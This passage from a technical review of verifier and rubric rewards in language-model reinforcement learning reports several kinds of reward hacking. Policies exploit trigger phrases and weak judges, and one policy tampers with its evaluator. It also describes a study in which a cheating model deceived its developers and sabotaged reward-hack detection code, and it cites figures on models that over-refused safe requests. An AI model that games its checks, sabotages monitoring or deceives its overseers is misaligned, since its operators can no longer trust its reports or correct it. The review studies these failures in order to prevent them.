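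Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average *true* advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. In the group with 3 right answers out of 8, a right answer has an advantage of +1.29 and a wrong one −0.77. If a trigger phrase appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1.29 − 3 × 0.77) / 4, or about −0.26. A common phrase with a negative value tends to cause collapse. If the value is positive, training usually reaches a plateau. A rare phrase with a negative value tends to fade before the policy can exploit it.

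J at the start of training does not predict any of this. Few answers contain the trigger at first, so the verifier looks nearly perfect, but its false-positive rate approaches 100% as the policy learns to use the trigger. In another test, the team used verifiers that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. These verifiers made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted near misses on both sides, yet the policies trained on them did worse, probably because they learned to overshoot or undershoot.

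Policies can also learn to avoid false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both kept improving at arithmetic. If a verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject, the policy can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing on that subject.

The damage from an error in the reward rule also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error did not harm it. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policies stopped exploiting "python" altogether.

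These errors were planted in a simple task, but natural ones show a similar range of outcomes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming problems with weak tests. The weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points, while accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow, so the policy was being rewarded for faults it already had, not learning to produce more of them. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an audit could have identified before training.

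A policy trained against a language-model judge did much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of its outputs became the same generic opening phrase, which the judge accepted as correct. Deterministic rules can fail this way too. One checker for logic puzzles tested a model's predictions but not the general rule meant to produce them, and trained models learned to list predictions without finding a rule.

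*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) offers a way to predict these outcomes before training. The November study trained a policy with 4 billion parameters against several degraded verifiers, while an exact verifier scored the same answers. One of the most useful measurements was how often a degraded verifier chose the wrong answer when it had to select one, because these mistakes affect the direction in which training moves the policy. One degraded verifier got about 21% of these selections wrong, and training against it reduced the true reward in every replication. The method needs an exact verifier for comparison, which most developers don't have.

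### What repairs have achieved

The cheapest repair for a rule that rejects too much is a second opinion on its rejections. TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that looks only at answers the rule has already refused. It can overturn a rejection but never an acceptance. Xu and colleagues compared it with the rule alone when training two Qwen models:

| Starting model | Verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
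|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule + TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule + TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

TinyV added only 6% overhead to training. But most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the team built from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The rule was also known to make mistakes on the training problems, so a developer with an ordinary dataset should expect a smaller gain.

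Part of the benefit comes from getting a training signal from groups of answers that would otherwise provide none. Early in one run, the rule marked every answer wrong for 50% of the problems, while stronger language models did so for only 35%.

When errors are random and a developer knows their rates, arithmetic can remove the bias. Replace each reward r with

(r − f₊) / J

With false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% and 20%, an accepted answer now receives 1.27 and a rejected one −0.07. A right answer averages 0.80 × 1.27 − 0.20 × 0.07 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, just as under a perfect verifier. The corrected rewards vary more when J is small. At J = 0.1, the rewards for accepted and rejected answers differ by 10, so each mistaken verdict causes a large error in the update. Developers have to apply the correction after GRPO standardises the rewards, because standardising would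 cancel it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a variant that needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates by having a small language model recheck some of the rule's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised scores from 20.4 to 31.2 when the errors depended on format, but added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real rule. It failed when wrong answer keys followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates, and only correcting the keys helped.

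Developers can repair a weak test suite by adding tests, but new tests can be wrong too. In one attempt, the reference solution failed 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote. It therefore makes sense to keep a new test only if the reference solution passes it. A repair loop that checked each test this way fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Developers can also start with the weakest suites. In the study of leaky tests, repairing the 18 weakest removed about half of the undeserved passes.

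Errors that the policy has learned to exploit are harder to repair. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this once every 10 steps overcame most plateaus, but it prevented the collapse caused by "python" only when done every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

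Another team retrained a language-model judge to reject the phrases that had fooled it. Retraining prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a fresh search found new phrases that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered only one task or a few models.

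### Why random rewards sometimes help

A reward that ignores the answer has J = 0, so on average a model should learn nothing from it. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, which Gupta and Joshi discuss, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

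Researchers have proposed three explanations. The original study attributes the effect to clipping, which treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. With the usual limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.05 to more than 0.06 in one update brings no further benefit. A token at 0.90 would reach a probability of 1 before it hit the limit, so clipping never limits its increase. Random rewards push both kinds of token up and down equally often, but clipping stops more of the upward pushes on unlikely tokens. The policy therefore drifts towards what it already tends to do. Qwen already tends to solve maths problems with code-like reasoning, which works well.

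*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced little or unstable improvement, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

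A third group of researchers attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and report that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

The evidence of contamination is strong for MATH-500, and contamination explains why the gains shrink on newer tests. But it can't easily explain gains in models that haven't memorised the benchmark. Clipping and memorisation could also work together, since a drift towards likely tokens would help a model reproduce a solution it had seen. A cleaner test would be to give random rewards to several strong models, with and without clipping, and evaluate them on problems written after their training data ended.

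The dispute affects much of the evidence on verifiers, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's score on an old benchmark by 21 points, a rise of that size is poor evidence that a verifier works.

### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

A policy that learns to cheat a verifier may also learn that cheating is acceptable elsewhere. The best-known evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025). They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then ran reinforcement learning in real training environments they knew could be cheated.

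When the model began to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to earning reward. It deceived its developers and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. RLHF on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks.

The researchers had taught the model how to cheat and chosen environments that let it succeed, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The effect depended on what the model took cheating to mean. When the researchers told the model in its training prompts that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

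Reward hacking can also pass from one model to another. In the Countdown-Code experiment, six models learned to imitate reasoning traces, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off. This is a reason to filter the examples used for SFT by true correctness, even if a later stage will use a better verifier. The experiment covered cheating on the same kind of task, so it can't show whether inherited cheating spreads to unrelated behaviour.

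### Conditions for using a rule as a reward

No study has found a value of J above which a verifier is safe. The nearest thing to a threshold in the survey comes from one experiment with language-model judges, in which those with accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse and those with 92% or more improved it. A developer can still test whether a rule meets these conditions:

1. J is clearly positive on the policy's own answers, in every large category of problem. People or a stronger checker should label a random sample of answers, so that the developer can estimate both error rates. If the rule accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its false-positive rate on such answers is probably below 1%. Rad and colleagues' results show why the sign matters, and the drop in recall from maths to science shows why one overall figure isn't enough.

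2. The policy has no easy way to trigger a false positive. Before training, the developer can give the verifier empty, irrelevant and nearly correct answers, then look for features that the accepted wrong answers share. To find risky phrases, Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 answers from the starting model and measured how common each phrase was and how often it went with success.

3. An independent check keeps agreeing with the reward during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the data available in an ordinary run generally can't reveal accepted errors, because a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one. The developer therefore has to audit a sample of accepted answers at intervals, and stop if the reward rises while audited correctness falls. Moya and colleagues also used such audits to correct the updates, which reduced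 accepted errors and increased correctness even when they audited only some of the answers.

4. The policy can't alter the verifier. The developer can test this by trying to change the tests, the answer key or the recorded score from inside the environment where the policy works. In one experiment that left the evaluator open to change, the policy ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems.

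5. The rule does better than a random reward on problems newer than the model. The developer should run the same training with random verdicts, and with a reward for format alone, on more than one family of models. If the gains are similar, the rule's verdicts probably did not cause them.

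## Rules for answers that no program can check

Most requests to an assistant have no reference answer that a program can check against. A program can count the words in a summary, but it can't determine whether an apology sounds sincere or whether medical advice leaves out a danger. For such requests, some developers write rules that list what a good answer should contain and ask a language model to check each point. Others use a reference answer and reward the policy for reasoning that raises the probability it assigns to that answer.

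### OpenAI's rules for refusals

Mu and colleagues wanted rules because human safety labels were slow to collect and hard to get right. When ranking replies about self-harm, for example, some labellers favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is little use to people elsewhere. The team's first PPO run with human safety data produced a model that refused every safe request in the evaluation. The data had too few comparisons in which refusing a safe request was the bad reply, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

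The team's rules are built from yes-or-no statements about a reply, called propositions. If φ is the grading model's probability that a proposition is true of the reply, the total reward is

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the w's are weights. There is a separate set of weights for requests the model should refuse firmly, decline with sympathy, or answer. The full formulas have 18 to 23 terms, but three are enough to show how they work. Suppose a user asks for help with a fraud, and the weights are +2 for refusing, −1 for judgemental language and −3 for complying:

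| Reply | Refuses | Judgemental | Complies | R_rm | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| Instructions for the fraud | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.5 | −2.90 | −1.40 |

The helpfulness model alone would prefer the instructions. Adding the rule score puts the replies in the intended order.

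To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the rules. For each pair of replies, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total of the worse reply − total of the better reply)

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. In the example, the polite refusal scores only 0.80 higher than the lecture, so the loss for that pair is 0.20. Changing the weight on judgemental language from −1 to −1.25 would widen the gap to 1.01 and remove the loss. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions. But the grader had to be a large model, since the largest got 93.6% of the propositions right and the smallest got 43.8%.

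The team then trained policies with PPO on the total reward. Researchers compared their replies without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-trained model avoided most of the needless refusals that came with human labels, but produced more unsafe content. Mu and colleagues combine the two columns in an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human labels. The score weights both kinds of failure equally, so a developer who thinks an unsafe answer is much worse than a needless refusal might still choose the human labels. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found disallowed content in about 4% of replies from the rule-trained model and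 0.2% from the one trained with human labels.

This method suits refusals because a few sentences can describe a good refusal. Mu and colleagues expected more trouble with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. They suggested using rules to enforce simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences to assess qualities such as coherence.

### A separate rubric for every prompt

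OpenAI used the same few sets of rules for many prompts. Later methods write a new list of criteria, called a rubric or checklist, for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used GRPO with the reward

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 if a language-model judge finds that the answer meets a criterion and 0 otherwise. RLVR is the special case in which the only criterion is a match with the answer key.

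One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. With the weights that the team used in training, the rubric is:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 |
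| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower, safer dose | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 |

Suppose an answer does the calculation correctly and then recommends all 780 units at once, which is dangerous. A weighted sum still gives the answer partial credit because it meets the first and fifth criteria, so its reward is 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. A careless judge might also credit the fourth criterion because the calculation is there, which would raise the reward to 0.45.

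Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, which worked better than adding up the criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and compared it with simpler rewards on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
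| Judge's mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone adds about 8 points, and a rubric written from a reference answer adds 12. A model with a good reference answer can therefore write rubrics about as useful as those written by people. However, HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage over the judge's unaided mark was at most 7% in relative terms.

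Rubrics can also be used alongside answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a team that scored closed questions with checks and open ones with rubrics. The survey reports that the team got better results this way than with either reward alone.

### Turning checklists into pairs for DPO

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used checklists to label preference pairs. They had small models write answers of varying quality to 130,000 real user requests, then asked a model with 72 billion parameters to list the ways an answer could fail and give each item an importance from 0 to 100. They then made the pairs as follows:

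1. The policy writes two answers to each request.
2. The 72B model scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the average.
3. If a program can check the item exactly, its result (0 or 100) is averaged with the model's score.
4. The item scores are combined into one total, weighted by importance.
5. The method keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and labels the answer with the higher total as chosen.

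Suppose a user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis for a child in under 50 words:

| Item | Importance | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains photosynthesis | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| Has fewer than 50 words | 100 | 90 | 35 |
| Suits a child | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| **Weighted total** | | **78** | **67** |

Answer A becomes the chosen answer. DPO uses only this label, so training on the pair may also make the model slightly worse at writing for children. Because the label depends on the total score, an answer can be chosen despite doing worse on the item that caused the pair to be kept. Averaging over many pairs should reduce such side effects, but a developer who cares about one item should check its scores separately.

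The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with offline DPO and changed only the source of the labels. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models that did well on RewardBench, a test of how accurately a reward model ranks pairs of answers:

| Source of labels | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 75.0 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
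| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| The 72B judge, no checklist | 73.0 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| The 72B judge, with checklists | 77.3 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and checklists did best on all of them. The last two test general chat, with adjustments for style or length, and Skywork did better on those. The paper's title is therefore too broad. Checklists also barely raised the score on the stricter version of IFEval, from 72.5 to 72.6.

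The comparison with the same judge working without a checklist is good evidence that the checklists themselves helped. Oddly, the checklist scores were less accurate than the specialised reward models on most of RewardBench. They were weakest on safety, at 71.4% accuracy compared with Skywork's 93.0%, and the team doesn't recommend checklists as a substitute for safety training.

Checklists also make DPO require much more compute. Training took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs, but scoring the answers took 92 hours on the same hardware. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the scoring time to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

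### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Scale AI designed to tell these faults apart.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The judge that scored answers during training was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, in others. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's must therefore come from how the judge and the panel applied the rubric.

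Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They measured the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

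The 65% is the undeserved share of credits gained since the previous check, not of the model's whole reward. It shows that late in training, most of the apparent progress under the weak medical judge was false. On HealthBench, the policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

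The most common mistake, as in the bicarbonate example, was to give credit when a criterion asked for two things and the answer included only one. This accounted for 32.9% of the wrong credits. In other cases, judges inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore help with either judge.

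The team also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They showed the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the policy could not see the rubric:

Δ = average per token of [log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, rubric)]

As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, Δ rises towards zero. In all four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, Δ peaked or levelled off in the middle of training, while the judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use this change in Δ as a signal to stop training.

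How quickly a policy finds a judge's weakness depends on the weakness. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to judges in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

### When the rubric leaves something out

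A better judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model from the strong-judge medical run with the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale show what changed:

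| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify correctness or penalised unwanted content. Listing facts that an answer should mention is easier than listing every false or irrelevant statement it might contain. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

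Adding a few criteria about mistakes may not be enough. In one test, Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" criteria from the rubrics, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes another model will make. Viswanathan and colleagues had a similar problem when their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and leave out unnecessary information.

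*Rubric Dropout* removes some criteria at random at each training step, so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training.

The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues is also limited, because they ran each configuration only once and did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would fix the decline. The 78.4% figure is based on the preferences of language models, which might exaggerate the harm from longer answers if they favour short ones. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. The best way to settle this would be to have doctors compare the same answers without seeing the rubric.

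### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

If a question has a reference answer but no reliable way to compare other answers with it, the policy's own probabilities can provide a reward. In VeriFree, the method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy writes its reasoning z, and the training program then inserts the reference answer y*. The reward is the probability of that answer after the reasoning:

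r = π(y* | x, z)

If a piece of reasoning leads the policy to give the reference answer 30% of the time, an exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.3. VeriFree would give a reward of 0.3 every time, which has the same average with less noise. It also needs no separate verifier.

This equivalence holds only if there is exactly one correct way to write the answer. Suppose the reference is 8/5. If good reasoning leads the policy to write "1.6" 70% of the time and "8/5" 25% of the time, it is right 95% of the time but receives a reward of only 0.25. If worse reasoning leads it to write "8/5" 40% of the time and a wrong answer the rest of the time, it receives 0.40. Training also makes the reference answer more probable, so the policy may learn the expected format, which would reduce this problem. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent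 answers to a maths dataset, results improved only slightly.

VeriFree raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MMLU-Pro from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a model as verifier. But the team trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens, and the general benchmarks were multiple choice, so the results are weak evidence about long answers.

Long answers are hard to score because one unlikely token can make the whole answer improbable. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares two three-token answers, one with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities makes the second answer five times as likely as the first, although the only difference might be a synonym. RLPR averages them instead, which gives 0.54 and 0.55. It then subtracts the average that the reference answer gets without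 reasoning, so the reward reflects how much the reasoning helped.

Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based reward and 49.4% for VeriFree. People also labelled answers to 50 general questions as right or wrong. The rule ranked a right answer above a wrong one 61% of the time, counting ties as half, and a trained verifier did so 69% of the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLPR did so about 90% of the time.

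Averaging has its own weakness. Most words in a long answer are easy to predict from the words before them, so the most important token has little effect on the score. Suppose one token in a ten-token reference answer is a date, and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.95. If the reasoning gives the correct date a probability of 0.90, the reward before the subtraction is 0.945. If it gives the date a probability of 0.01, the reward is still 0.856.

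Both methods reward reasoning that leads to one reference answer. That makes sense for a science question with a short answer, but much less for a poem or a piece of advice, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. Gupta and Joshi note that these rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

### Where human preferences are still needed

Human preferences are still the best starting point for creative writing, humour, tone and ordinary conversation, because the goal is to produce something people like. A rubric can check whether a story has the requested characters, but a story can meet every such requirement and still be dull. People can also judge trade-offs, such as whether an extra paragraph of detail is worth reading, and rubrics omit much of this judgement.

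People are still needed when a stronger model is the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning models learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. These answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Without human readers, a developer could easily mistake that score for a real improvement in writing.

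When a question is about values, people also have to decide what the rules should be. A grader can detect whether a reply refuses a request, but the developer has to choose which requests the model should refuse and how many needless refusals are acceptable. The preferences of the people affected can inform that choice, but those people may disagree, and a single reward will hide their disagreement.

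Developers should also keep some human comparisons out of training and use them to test whether people still prefer the policy's newer answers as its rubric score rises.

Human preferences are a poor test of facts that people can't easily check. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare images with descriptions that contained errors. Participants noticed only 70% of the errors a model made before reinforcement learning. The team also warns that training for accuracy alone can leave errors that are harder for people to spot. For medical or scientific answers, developers therefore need experts or reliable sources to check the facts, even if ordinary users can judge whether the explanation is clear.
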